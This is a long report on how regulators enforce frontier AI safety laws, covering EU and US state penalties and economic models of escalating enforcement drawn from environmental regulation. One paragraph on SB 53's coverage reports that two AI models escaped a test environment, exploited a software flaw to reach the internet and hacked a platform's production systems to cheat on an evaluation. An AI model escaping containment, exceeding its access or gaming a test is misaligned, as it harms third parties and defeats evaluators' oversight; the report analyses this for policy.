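# Selective Enforcement Against AI Developers and Its Effect on Safety Compliance

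## What selective enforcement is and why regulators practise it

A regulator enforces selectively when it applies the same rules with different intensity to different firms. It may inspect one company every month and another every few years, or fine one firm and send another a warning letter for the same breach. Tax authorities and food inspectors also work this way because no agency has the staff to watch everyone. People often use the term "selective enforcement" to accuse a regulator of bias, though much of it is ordinary prioritisation.

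In 2025 and 2026, governments in Europe and the United States gave regulators their first powers to punish frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Those regulators now have to choose whom to investigate and how severely to punish. Some developers cooperate readily. Others, known as holdouts, decline a voluntary code or refuse to work with a regulator, and can do so without breaking any law. Whether it is worthwhile to treat cooperative developers leniently and holdouts harshly depends first on the criteria the regulator uses to select among developers.

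Selection by record means that the regulator uses a firm's past violations to decide how strictly to treat it. This gives a developer a reason to comply today to avoid scrutiny later, but only if the regulator can detect violations.

Regulators who select by cooperation reward firms that sign codes, share documents or report their own failures. The best-known case in AI is the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives signatories a simpler way to show compliance. Developers then have a reason to do whatever earns better treatment, such as signing a document, which is easier than delaying a release but may not make their models safer.

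Under selection by identity, a regulator chooses which developers to pursue based on their size, nationality or political standing. A developer can't change its nationality or political standing by complying with the rules, so this kind of selection gives it little reason to take more care. It does have a reason to change its identity by staying small, moving risky work into another company or courting officials. Selection by identity can sometimes be defended, since size can be a rough proxy for how much damage a firm could do.

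### Who can enforce safety rules against frontier developers

The list is short, and the maximum penalties on it differ enormously.

- The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run evaluations and request access to models, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine a company merely for refusing a request for information, wherever that company has its headquarters, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, reported.
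- California's attorney general enforces SB 53, a law of September 2025. The maximum is $1 million per violation, scaled to severity, and Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) lists what counts: failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement that the law forbids, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own safety framework.
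- New York's attorney general will enforce the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027, the date given in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
- Illinois's attorney general gets the same $1 million and $3 million maximums on the same day, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as a first among the states.
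- Federal agencies have no frontier safety statute to enforce and rely on general powers. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, can act against deceptive claims, including claims about safety, but it generally needs an order against the firm first and can seek fines only once the firm breaks it.

New York and Illinois have therefore already written a little selection by record into their penalties. California has not.

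The state laws may not last in their present form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that an executive order President Trump signed on 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress could override one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would do so for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would combine an override with a federal duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. Until something like these proposals passes, the three state laws amount to what Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety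 Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls "essentially a national framework".

### When a fine deters

The standard account of deterrence goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 analysed lawbreaking as a choice between costs. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of the economics of pollution enforcement, gives the version that most later work starts from. A firm treats fines like any other cost of doing business. Let *c* be the cost of complying, *p* the chance of inspection and *D* the fine. The firm complies if and only if

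*c* ≤ *p* × *D*.

The right-hand side is the expected penalty, the chance of being caught and punished multiplied by the size of the penalty. (In this simple version an inspection always finds the violation and a fine always follows.)

Suppose compliance costs a firm 200, the chance of inspection is 50% and the fine for a violation is 300. The expected penalty is 150, so the firm violates and saves 50 on average. The regulator can remove this gain by raising either the fine to 400 or the chance of inspection to two in three. Either change raises the expected penalty to 200, the same as the cost of compliance.

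Firms have different compliance costs, so they rarely all start or stop complying at once. If *F*(*x*) is the share of firms whose compliance cost is no more than *x*, the share that complies is *F*(*p* × *D*). More inspections or bigger fines never reduce compliance in this model, but they may not raise it either. For example, if every firm's compliance cost is above 300 and the fine is 300, moving from occasional to certain inspection does not increase compliance.

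With the actual maximum fines in the formula, the gap between EU and state penalties looks very wide. Under SB 53, a developer that cares only about money and is certain to be caught will spend at most $1 million to avoid a single violation. That is enough to get a document published but probably far too little to hold back a flagship model. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum EU fine of €300 million, so even a 1% chance of paying it makes an expected penalty of €3 million.

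This is too pessimistic about the states in some respects. Violations can add up, and developers also care about lawsuits, customers and their own staff. Some firms also seem to be honest without being forced to be. Heyes notes that when economists model how much firms report about their own pollution and set every enforcement variable to zero, the predicted reporting does not fall to zero.

A maximum penalty can also make violations more serious. Heyes points out that once a firm has decided to violate, how far it goes depends only on how fast the penalty rises with the seriousness of the breach. A penalty already at its legal maximum doesn't rise, so a developer that expects to pay $1 million anyway has no financial reason to keep the violation small.

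### Why regulators do not simply raise fines or inspect everyone

In the formula, a large enough fine can make up for almost any shortage of inspectors, but legislators limit fines. A California State Assembly committee analysis records that amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Large fines would face political limits even without statutory ones. Heyes quotes the economist Winston Harrington, who wrote that "severe but rarely used penalties might seem capricious and unfair", and a regulator that catches one violator in a hundred and ruins it would have trouble defending the choice.

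A firm's assets also limit how far penalties can deter it. Nobody can collect more than a company owns, so threatening a fine above that amount adds no deterrence. Lawyers call a firm in this position judgement-proof. Heyes cites evidence from Ringleb and Wiggins that large American corporations exploited this limit by placing their most hazardous activities in subsidiaries with few assets. Large frontier developers could easily pay any of the state fines, so for them the limit matters when a disaster costs more than the company is worth.

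Higher fines also give firms more reason to fight them. A firm can reduce its penalty by polluting less or by hiring lawyers to contest it, and a higher fine makes both more attractive. In a model by Nowell and Shogren, which Heyes surveys, raising the fine can increase illegal dumping for this reason. William Reilly, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, said that firms contested four out of five of the agency's decisions in court.

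The remaining option is inspection, but inspectors are scarce. Stan reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began. The New York State Senate's text helps fund staff by charging large frontier developers a share of the cost of running the office that supervises them. Inspecting more often can also backfire. Heyes argues that frequent, shallow inspections encourage firms to invest in being hard to inspect, for example by keeping clean areas of a plant for show, and that regulators should prefer fewer, more thorough visits.

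Officials are also reluctant to punish the violations they do find. In an average year of the period Harrington studied, Connecticut issued notices for about 800 known air pollution violations. It imposed penalties in 21 of those cases, averaging $221 each, or roughly $6 per known violation. Field studies of inspectors describe a good deal of bargaining behind this kind of leniency, with officials overlooking some breaches in return for progress on others.

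Some selective enforcement is surely weakness, but Heyes and Rickman showed in 1999 that overlooking violations can raise compliance when penalties are capped. A firm might face two rules, each costing 15 to follow, with a maximum fine of 10 for breaking either. If the regulator detects and punishes every violation, the firm breaks both rules and pays 20. If the regulator offers to ignore one violation in exchange for compliance with the other rule, the firm accepts, because 15 is less than 20, and it now follows one rule instead of none.

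The deal works only on some firms. If each rule had cost the firm 5 to obey, it would have obeyed both under full enforcement, and the same deal would have halved its compliance. A regulator that cannot see firms' costs has to guess which kind of firm is more common. The deal also assumes that the regulator can tolerate the violation it ignores, which may be true of late paperwork but is much harder to accept when the violation concerns the security of a dangerous model.

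### How AI developers differ from factories

Most of this theory originated in work on factories and pollution, and frontier developers differ from factories in ways that matter for all three kinds of selectivity.

The frontier AI laws cover only a small number of companies, so a regulator can get to know each one, and 36 evaluators are less overstretched than their number suggests. An environmental agency supervises thousands of sites and can sensibly aim to raise the share that complies. But the average compliance rate means little for AI developers, because a single violator may cause the disaster. With so few firms, any decision to investigate one will also look personal, whatever the regulator's reason.

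The harm the laws aim to prevent is rare and very large. SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York uses the same definition, and its highest fine, $3 million, is 0.3% of that damage figure. Regulators can detect a careless factory's pollution in the river on any day, but a careless developer may go years without a catastrophe. A record without disasters is therefore weak evidence that a developer has been careful, so regulators have to punish missing precautions before anyone is hurt.

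Precaution is hard to measure, though, even for air pollution. Heyes cites a 1979 US General Accounting Office estimate that only 3% of the sources officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. For frontier models, the regulator often lacks even an agreed limit to check against. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench rules that don't work, and waiting may leave society exposed. Companies hold much of the expertise, so SB 53 lets developers design their own risk management and makes government bodies responsible for verifying it. Developers therefore write the commitments that the state can punish them for breaking, and vague commitments are harder to break than precise ones.

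In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan reported that they did it to cheat on the evaluation they were undergoing. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) found that SB 53 did not cover the episode, apparently because the statute counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The California State Assembly analysis notes that amendments had narrowed several categories to incidents that result in actual harm. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026),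 a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A regulator that depends on developers for its information has a strong motive to reward those that disclose more, but little means of telling whether they are also safer.

Finally, a lead over rivals is worth a great deal, which raises the cost of compliance in the deterrence condition. Suppose a safety test costs $2 million to run and delays a model by a month in which it would have earned $100 million. Compliance then costs $102 million, and with a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to reach $204 million before a developer that cared only about money would run the test. Much of this cost disappears if all developers must wait the month, because none of them loses its place, but if the regulator holds only one developer to the rule, that developer bears the full cost and its rivals benefit. No American state can impose a fine that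 large for a single violation, so a regulator there needs something else to threaten or offer, and the obvious candidate is how strictly it will treat the developer next time.

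## How escalation by record creates a reason to comply

In the 1980s, American pollution regulators inspected rarely and fined lightly, yet most firms still seemed to comply. *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy* (Cohen, 1998), a review of the research, reports that the median fine imposed by Environmental Protection Agency officials in 1995 was between $5,000 and $10,000. It also cites Magat and Viscusi's estimate that American pulp and paper mills averaged 75% compliance between 1982 and 1985. Official statistics probably overstated compliance, but the rate was still far higher than such small expected penalties should produce.

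In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, Harrington (1988) introduced what became the standard model of escalating enforcement, in which inspections and penalties increase with a firm's past violations and decrease when it returns to compliance. Harrington called the extra incentive to comply that a firm has when its current conduct determines how strictly the regulator will treat it later "enforcement leverage".

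### Two groups and a way back

The regulator sorts firms into a relaxed group and a strict group. It inspects a firm in the relaxed group with probability *p*₁ and fines it *F*₁ for a violation. The probability *p*₂ and the fine *F*₂ are both higher in the strict group. In each round, which might be a quarter or a year, a firm either pays *c* to comply or violates. Inspections always reveal whether the firm complied.

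Firms change groups in only two ways. If an inspector catches a firm violating in the relaxed group, the regulator moves it to the strict group. If an inspector finds a firm complying in the strict group, the regulator moves it back to the relaxed group with probability *u*. A firm in the strict group therefore can't return to the relaxed group by complying unless it is inspected.

The firm can follow one of four policies: always comply, never comply, comply only in the strict group, or comply only in the relaxed group. It picks the policy with the lowest expected cost over all future rounds. A cost one round ahead counts for a fraction *β*, called the discount factor, of the same cost today.

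Take a firm that violates in the relaxed group and complies in the strict group. Let *V*₁ be its expected total cost when it starts in the relaxed group, and *V*₂ the same when it starts in the strict group. Each is this round's cost plus the discounted cost of wherever the firm lands next:

*V*₁ = *p*₁ × *F*₁ + *β* × ((1 − *p*₁) × *V*₁ + *p*₁ × *V*₂)

*V*₂ = *c* + *β* × (*p*₂ × *u* × *V*₁ + (1 − *p*₂ × *u*) × *V*₂)

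The other policies have similar pairs of equations, with the cost of compliance or the expected fine in the appropriate place.

### A worked example

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, chose convenient numbers for a laboratory test of the model. The regulator inspects 20% of the time in the relaxed group and 50% of the time in the strict group. The fines are 50 and 300, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose compliance costs the firm 200 per round and a clean inspection in the strict group gives it a 90% chance of return. The equations become

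*V*₁ = 10 + 0.9 × (0.8 × *V*₁ + 0.2 × *V*₂)

*V*₂ = 200 + 0.9 × (0.45 × *V*₁ + 0.55 × *V*₂)

and their solution is about 599 for *V*₁ and 877 for *V*₂. The firm can compare this with its alternatives.

| Policy | Expected cost from the relaxed group | Expected cost from the strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Comply only in the strict group | 599 | 877 |
| Comply only in the relaxed group | 2,000 | 1,500 |
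| Never comply | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The firm's cheapest strategy, whichever group it starts in, is to comply only in the strict group. Compliance there costs 200, which is 50 more than the expected penalty of 150 (half of 300), but it gives the firm a 45% chance of moving to the relaxed group. For a firm that never complies, being in the strict group costs 500 more than being in the relaxed group (1,500 against 1,000). A 45% chance of avoiding that extra cost, discounted by one round, is worth 202.5. Together with the avoided penalty of 150, this means the firm would pay up to 352.5 per round to comply.

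If a clean inspection gives only a 10% chance of return, and the fines and inspections stay the same, complying in the strict group costs the firm about 1,737 in total. It expects to pay only 1,500 if it never complies, so it violates. The chance of escape has fallen to 5% per round, which is worth 22.5 and doesn't cover the extra 50. In this model, a regulator that never lets firms leave the strict group gets no leverage from it, however harsh the group is.

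Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, derives a general threshold. With Harrington's rules for moving firms, a firm complies in the strict group if its compliance cost is no more than

*p*₂ × *F*₂ + *β* × *p*₂ × *u* × (*p*₂ × *F*₂ − *p*₁ × *F*₁) / (1 − *β* × (1 − *p*₁)).

The first term is the ordinary expected penalty, and the rest is leverage. Leverage grows with the chance of return and with the gap between the expected penalties in the two groups. Under these rules, a fine for a first violation narrows that gap, so the regulator has the most leverage when it doesn't fine first violations and imposes the legal maximum in the strict group.

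### The firm with the good record is the one that violates

The same firm violates whenever it is in the relaxed group. The threat of transfer to the strict group is too weak to deter it, because the firm can always avoid the higher fine by complying after the transfer. A firm that intends to comply everywhere pays 200 per round in either group, so a transfer costs it nothing. Friesen shows that a firm complies in both groups only if its compliance cost is no more than the expected penalty in the relaxed group (10 in the example).

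Over many rounds the firm spends 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.45), or about 31%, of its time in the strict group, which is also its compliance rate. The regulator inspects it in about 29% of rounds on average. If the regulator inspected at that rate regardless of record and always fined 300, the expected penalty would be about 88 and the firm would never comply. Leverage therefore raises compliance from zero to 31% with no more inspections, but the firm is still in violation more than two-thirds of the time.

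The firm never pays the fine of 300, because it complies whenever that fine applies. It pays only the occasional 50 for a first offence, about 7 per round on average. Low fines are therefore poor evidence that enforcement is failing, although an outsider would probably take them to mean that the regulator had become lenient. A failing regulator would also collect low fines.

The regulator could get more compliance by lowering the firm's chance of return from the strict group. In the example, the firm complies in that group as long as this chance is above about 22%. At 22%, the firm stays in the group longer and complies about 64% of the time, although the regulator has to inspect it in 39% of rounds. But the firm is then almost indifferent between complying and violating, and a slightly higher compliance cost would make it stop complying altogether.

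If the strict group also burdened compliant firms, for example with compulsory outside audits or slower approvals, a firm in the relaxed group would have a reason to avoid being moved there. In the example, this burden would have to cost about 533 per round, more than two and a half times the cost of compliance, before the firm complied in both groups. Delay is so expensive for a frontier developer that slower approvals might be enough, if the regulator had the legal power to impose them.

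### What people did in the laboratory

Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students at Purdue University play the role of the firm for money. Each student made 61 choices between complying and violating, under compliance costs from 7 to 375 and chances of return of 10% and 90%. To reproduce the discount factor of 0.9, they gave every round a 90% chance of being followed by another.

In the setting of the worked example, the students complied 11% of the time in the relaxed group and 63% in the strict group, compared with 0% and 100% in the model. Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator*, had run a similar test with the choices labelled "Option A" and "Option B". Cason and Gangadharan report that compliance in that experiment was 12% in the relaxed group and 75% in the strict group. So the main pattern, including the low compliance of those with good records, doesn't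 seem to depend on the moral tone of the word "violate".

The chance of returning from the strict group affected violations much less than predicted. With a compliance cost of 200, cutting that chance from 90% to 10% was predicted to raise violations in the strict group from 0% to 100%, but they rose from 37% to 49%. A higher chance of return also reduced violations when compliance cost 375, where no effect was predicted.

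Slow forgiveness even produced more compliance overall. Across all choices at a cost of 200, students complied 42% of the time with a 10% chance of return and 30% of the time with a 90% chance. Students with the 10% chance spent three-quarters of their rounds in the strict group and complied about half the time there, even though violating paid better.

Cason and Gangadharan explain the results with a model in which people make mistakes, but make fewer of them when mistakes cost more. The model's predictions were within 14 percentage points of every violation rate they observed. They found no students who always complied or always violated, so a few students at the extremes can't account for the averages. If they are right, and a regulator sets the chance of return as low as theory permits, firms in the strict group would comply only about half the time because they would be nearly indifferent.

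Neither experiment is much evidence of how companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars would behave. A frontier developer has lawyers who can work out the scheme more carefully than a student with 45 minutes and about $13 at stake. It may therefore act more as the theory predicts, violating whenever its record is good.

### When the regulator does not know compliance costs

Harrington's model assumes that the regulator knows what compliance costs and that all firms are alike. Raymond (1999), in an article also called *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the results depend heavily on both assumptions and may not hold without them.

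In the worked example, suppose compliance costs half the firms 200 and the other half 300. With a 22% chance of return, only the lower-cost firms comply in the strict group, and overall compliance is about 32%. With a 67% chance, the higher-cost firms comply there too, but every firm leaves the strict group sooner, and overall compliance is about 38%. The regulator has to guess which chance is better, and if it misjudges the higher-cost firms, they may not comply at all.

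A firm whose cost is above the threshold at every setting will stay in the strict group and treat the fines as a running expense. It also uses up the regulator's budget. Shimshack and Ward (2019) point out that maintaining the same expected penalty is more expensive against frequent violators than against infrequent ones, because the regulator must keep paying to impose penalties. A single holdout that kept breaking the rules could take up much of a small AI regulator's time.

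With only a few developers to supervise, a regulator can study each one's compliance burden more closely than an environmental agency can. But much of that burden is the lead a developer loses by waiting, which changes whenever a rival releases a model. Developers also know more about their burden than the regulator does and have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

### When inspectors make mistakes

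The model also assumes that inspectors never miss a violation and never accuse a compliant firm. In the worked example, compliance is more sensitive to missed violations than to false accusations. A firm that violates in the strict group without being caught avoids the fine and may also return to the relaxed group with a clean record. The firm stops complying once inspectors miss more than about 27% of the violations they look at. If inspectors missed none, the firm would keep complying even if they wrongly accused it in up to 43% of inspections.

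For frontier AI, 27% is a narrow margin. An inspector can see whether a developer published a safety framework, but it is much harder to judge whether the developer's tests would have found a dangerous capability. Escalation is therefore likely to work better for rules about documents than for the precautions those documents describe.

Harford (1991), in *Measurement error and state-dependent pollution control enforcement*, found that treating firms according to their record could leave society better off than treating them all alike, even when faulty measurements affected both fines and transfers between groups. But in Harford's model the best fine is probably the maximum in both groups, which removes the discount for first offences. New York and Illinois set a lower maximum for a first violation, so they are closer to Harrington's design than to Harford's.

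False accusations do more harm when the strict group is permanent. In 1984, the economist Joseph Greenberg proposed adding a third group, for habitual offenders, that firms could never leave. Cason and Gangadharan note that this can cut violations dramatically compared with two groups, as long as inspectors never accuse the innocent. If inspectors sometimes do, every firm eventually ends up in the third group, however careful it is. The regulator then treats all firms alike again, at the greatest possible expense, because it has to inspect every firm in every round.

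A firm may also cut its pollution below the legal limit to reduce the risk of a mistaken prosecution, as Heyes (1998) explains in *Making Things Stick*. Similar caution from a developer of dangerous models would be welcome if it went into real safeguards, but a developer worried about its record may spend the money on whatever inspectors check. Heyes also regards the danger of punishing the innocent as one of the best arguments against very high penalties.

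### When a developer expects the race to end soon

Leverage works only if the firm cares about later rounds. The discount factor can represent the chance of another round that matters to the firm, as in the Purdue experiment. If that chance is 90%, the firm in the worked example would pay up to 352 to comply in the strict group. That maximum falls to about 202 at 50%, 170 at 25%, and the ordinary expected penalty of 150 at 0%.

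A developer that expects to win a race within a year or two may be close to the bottom of this range. It may think that after winning it will be too rich or too important for a state attorney general to pursue. A month's delay is also most damaging near the end of a race, so the developer's reason to violate grows as its concern for its record fades. A firm close to bankruptcy also has a short horizon.

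The regulator can partly counter this by reviewing firms more often. If a developer sees a 50% chance that its record will still matter in a year, it should see roughly an 84% chance that it will matter in three months. Quarterly reviews would impose the consequences of a violation while the developer still expects its record to matter, but they would require four times as many inspections as annual reviews, or shallower ones.

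Escalation can make even a patient developer spend only a limited amount on complying. A developer in the strict group can always refuse to comply and pay the maximum fine in every round, which costs at most ten times the maximum fine with a discount factor of 0.9. Under New York's maximum of $3 million for repeat violations, a scheme that punished one violation per year could never make a developer spend more than $30 million on complying. The month's delay in the earlier example cost $102 million. Punishing more violations per year would raise the limit, but it would have to more than triple to cover that delay. Under the EU's maximum fine, the limit for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion is €3 billion, so escalation can create a much stronger reason to comply there than in New York.

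### Choosing firms by lottery

Friesen found that a regulator doesn't need to look at firms' records before moving them into the strict group. Under Friesen's scheme, the regulator never inspects firms in the relaxed group. It moves them into the strict group at random and releases them only when an inspection finds them complying. A firm in the strict group has a reason to comply because it can then expect to spend time in the relaxed group. The strength of that reason depends on how long the firm expects to stay there, regardless of whether random selection or a violation would end its stay.

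The saving in inspections can be large. If a firm's compliance cost is 200 and the maximum fine is 300, getting it to comply 31% of the time requires inspections in about 16% of rounds under the best version of Harrington's scheme and about 9% under the random scheme. In the laboratory, Clark and colleagues found that schemes with fewer inspections achieved less compliance, and that Friesen's rule needed slightly fewer inspections than Harrington's.

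A lottery has some appeal when every investigation of an AI developer looks political, because nobody can accuse it of bias. But the regulator would learn nothing about the developers in the relaxed group, all of whom would be violating the rules in the model. A lottery also becomes impossible when compliance costs are high compared with the maximum fine, or when the regulator wants firms to comply nearly all the time. Both conditions are likely to hold for the most important AI safety rules.

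### Trading one rule for another

Heyes and Rickman analysed a bargain in which the regulator ignores a breach of one rule in return for compliance with another. This gives the regulator leverage within a single round, so the firm doesn't need to be patient, which makes the bargain attractive for use on a developer in a hurry. Its value depends on how compliance costs compare with the maximum fine. If those costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, such bargains help most when the maximum fine is 25. They do harm when it is above 50, because too many of the firms that accept would have obeyed both rules anyway.

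A regulator could combine the two ideas, as Heyes suggests, by basing how strictly it enforces one rule on a firm's record under another. A developer with a good security record might get more time to file its reports, and lose the extra time after a security failure.

Outsiders can undermine either arrangement. Heyes argues that private lawsuits may reduce compliance when a regulator deliberately lets violators off, because plaintiffs punish the firms the regulator has promised to spare. Firms then have less to gain from returning to the relaxed group. Frontier developers face several regulators at once, and one state's promise of leniency is worth less if another state's attorney general can sue over the same conduct.

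### Few developers and violations that cannot be undone

Compliance rates of 31% or even 64% are too low when one violator can cause a disaster, because safety then depends on how often all the developers comply at once. If five developers each complied independently 31% of the time, all five would comply in about one round in 360. At 64%, all five would comply in about one round in nine.

Escalation also takes effect only after a violation. This is tolerable when the first offence is a late report, because the regulator learns about the firm with little harm done. It is a poor plan when the first offence could be the theft of a dangerous model's weights, which later compliance cannot reverse.

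The most relevant result here is Friesen's finding that a regulator that wants every firm to comply all the time needs the same inspection rate whether it sorts firms into groups or treats them all alike. With a fine of 300 and a compliance cost of 200, that rate is two-thirds. An environmental agency could never afford this, but an AI regulator with only a few developers might, at least for a short list of rules. The AI regulator's problem is more likely to be a maximum fine that is lower than the cost of compliance.

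Friesen suggests that regulators will aim for full or nearly full compliance with rules on toxic substances and accept less where violations do less damage. A similar division would suit frontier AI. The regulator would closely inspect every developer's security and pre-release testing, whatever the developer's record. It would reserve escalation for late documents and incomplete incident reports, where it can tolerate a first violation and an inspector can usually tell whether one has occurred.

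## What escalation achieved in other regulated industries

American air pollution regulators have used a version of Harrington's two groups since at least the 1990s, on tens of thousands of plants. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated in *Escalation of Scrutiny* that without this escalation, pollution damages would have been 164% higher for the same total fines, or regulators would have needed 519% more in fines to keep damages the same. Both figures come from simulations, since nobody tested what happens when escalation is removed, so their accuracy depends on the estimated model of how plants behave.

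### High priority violators

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives each plant one of three statuses: in compliance, regular violator or high priority violator. It treats high priority violators most strictly. A plant becomes one after a serious breach, such as failing to obtain certain permits, or after repeated breaches. It loses that status only when it has resolved every outstanding violation, including those too minor to have triggered it.

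Blundell and colleagues describe a Texas oil refinery that had a period of minor violations and then, in 2011, a benzene leak from a pipeline after someone closed a valve that should have stayed open. Regulators made the refinery a high priority violator. When it had another minor release in 2012, similar to those before the leak, they doubled the fine because of that status. They returned the refinery to ordinary treatment in 2013, once it had made two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

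The data cover 107,705 plants in seven polluting industries from 2007 to 2013, with more than 2.3 million quarterly observations. About 88% of plants stayed in compliance throughout, and only 4% ever became high priority violators. In an average quarter, regulators inspected about 8% of the plants in compliance, 23% of regular violators and 40% of high priority violators. Fines for these three groups averaged about $40, $610 and $8,050 per plant. Some of this difference reflects worse violations, which the model accounts for.

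### Working out what enforcement costs a plant

Blundell and colleagues used when plants invested in pollution control to infer what they would pay to avoid an inspection. Suppose a plant in violation expects an investment to save it $500,000 in future fines, and it invests. A similar plant expects to save only $400,000 and doesn't invest. The investment must then cost the equivalent of between $400,000 and $500,000 in fines.

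The full calculation also has to separate the cost of fines from the costs of inspections, new violations and high priority status, which tend to rise together. This is possible because escalation varies across EPA regions and industries. A region that raises fines steeply for high priority violators doesn't necessarily raise inspections steeply too.

Blundell and colleagues reported in a 2019 draft that, in the version of their model that gives every plant the same costs, a large investment costs a plant the same as a $480,000 fine. Besides bringing extra fines and inspections, each quarter in high priority status burdens the average plant as much as a $10,900 fine would.

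Publicity may explain part of that extra cost. Until 2014, the EPA kept a "watch list" of high priority violators that were slow to fix their problems. Reporters obtained the list through freedom of information requests and published it, and the plants on it seem to have drawn more attention from local politicians and environmental groups. Blundell and colleagues also cite research by Matthew Johnson on American workplace safety rules, which found that publicising firms' violations can be costly to them.

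The burden of high priority status varies considerably among plants. In the main version of the model, a quarter in that status is equivalent to a fine of only $5,600 for the largest group, 44% of plants, and $38,500 for the next largest, 17% of plants.

### What happens in the model without escalation

Blundell and colleagues then changed the fines and let the simulated plants respond. The table gives averages per plant per quarter.

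| Fines | Plants in high priority status | Average fine | Pollution damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual escalation | 1.4% | $320 | $1.53 million |
| Same fine for all violators, total fines unchanged | 30.8% | $320 | $4.04 million |
| Same fine for all violators, damages unchanged | 2.8% | $1,980 | $1.53 million |
| Fines for high priority violators doubled | 1.0% | $360 | $1.48 million |
| Fines equal to the extra damage violators cause | 1.7% | $55,240 | $1.32 million |

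The 164% figure, in the second row, partly reflects the assumption that regulators collect the same total in fines as before. About seven times as many plants are in violation, so the average violator's fine falls from roughly $6,000 a quarter to about $1,000. Fewer plants then find repairs worthwhile, which adds violators and lowers the average fine further. A real regulator would probably not hold total fines constant while a third of its plants broke the law. The 519% figure, which assumes regulators raise fines until damages return to their old level, is probably the fairer measure of what escalation saves.

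The results also depend heavily on differences between plants. In the 2019 draft, Blundell and colleagues ran the same simulations with identical costs for every plant. Ending escalation raised damages by only about 21%, although fines had to be nearly five times as high to hold damages steady without it. When costs differ, a moderate fine for everyone leaves some plants in violation for a very long time, because their repairs are expensive or they don't much mind the fines. Under escalation, plants that can fix their problems cheaply do so early, and the rest hold out until the fines become high enough. This is useful to the EPA because its penalty policy requires it to treat similar violators similarly, so it can't simply set higher fines for the plants it thinks need them.

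The estimates are also imprecise. The simulated damages of $4.04 million have a standard error of $1.19 million, so the true increase could be well above or below 164%. The 90% confidence interval for the fines needed to keep damages constant runs from $1,465 to $6,750, and even the low end is more than four times the actual average.

Steeper escalation would have added little. Doubling the fines for high priority violators would have raised total fines by 13% but reduced damages by only 3.3%. High priority violators already faced fines about 13 times as high as regular violators did, so most plants that would respond to such a threat had probably done so already.

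The last row of the table shows that if every violator instead paid for the extra damage it caused, damages would fall by almost 14% and the share of regular violators would drop by more than half. Escalation punishes early violations lightly, so more of them occur than their harm would justify. The EPA accepts this because the alternative is to collect 173 times as much in fines. A regulator that found large fines easy to impose, or that feared first violations more, would have much less reason to accept it.

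Two of the model's assumptions limit what we can learn from it about AI. Blundell and colleagues assume that plants fall out of compliance by chance and choose whether to invest only once they are in violation. The results therefore measure how quickly plants repair problems, and they don't test Harrington's prediction that firms with good records will take less care. The simulations also leave inspection policy unchanged, because the model can't predict what a different policy would uncover, so regulators still inspect high priority violators much more often in every row of the table. The 164% and 519% figures therefore measure the value of escalating fines, together with the burden of the status itself, while the value of escalating inspections remains unknown.

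Blundell and colleagues also lacked detailed pollution data for most observations. The national inventory measures emissions only every three years, so they used average emissions for plants in each regulatory position. If high priority violators tend to be dirtier plants to begin with, the simulation may exaggerate the damage from adding ordinary plants to that group.

### Letting regulators choose whom to inspect

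A firm's record also helps a regulator decide where to inspect. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives some idea of how useful such information is, even when it is poor. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator, which had too few inspectors for the factories it supervised and chose for itself which ones to visit.

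*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, J-PAL's summary of the trial, describes how researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants in three districts to extra inspections between 2009 and 2011. Each of the 481 was certain to get one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each remaining quarter, or about three a year. The regulator could not choose which of them received the added visits. The other 479 plants continued as before.

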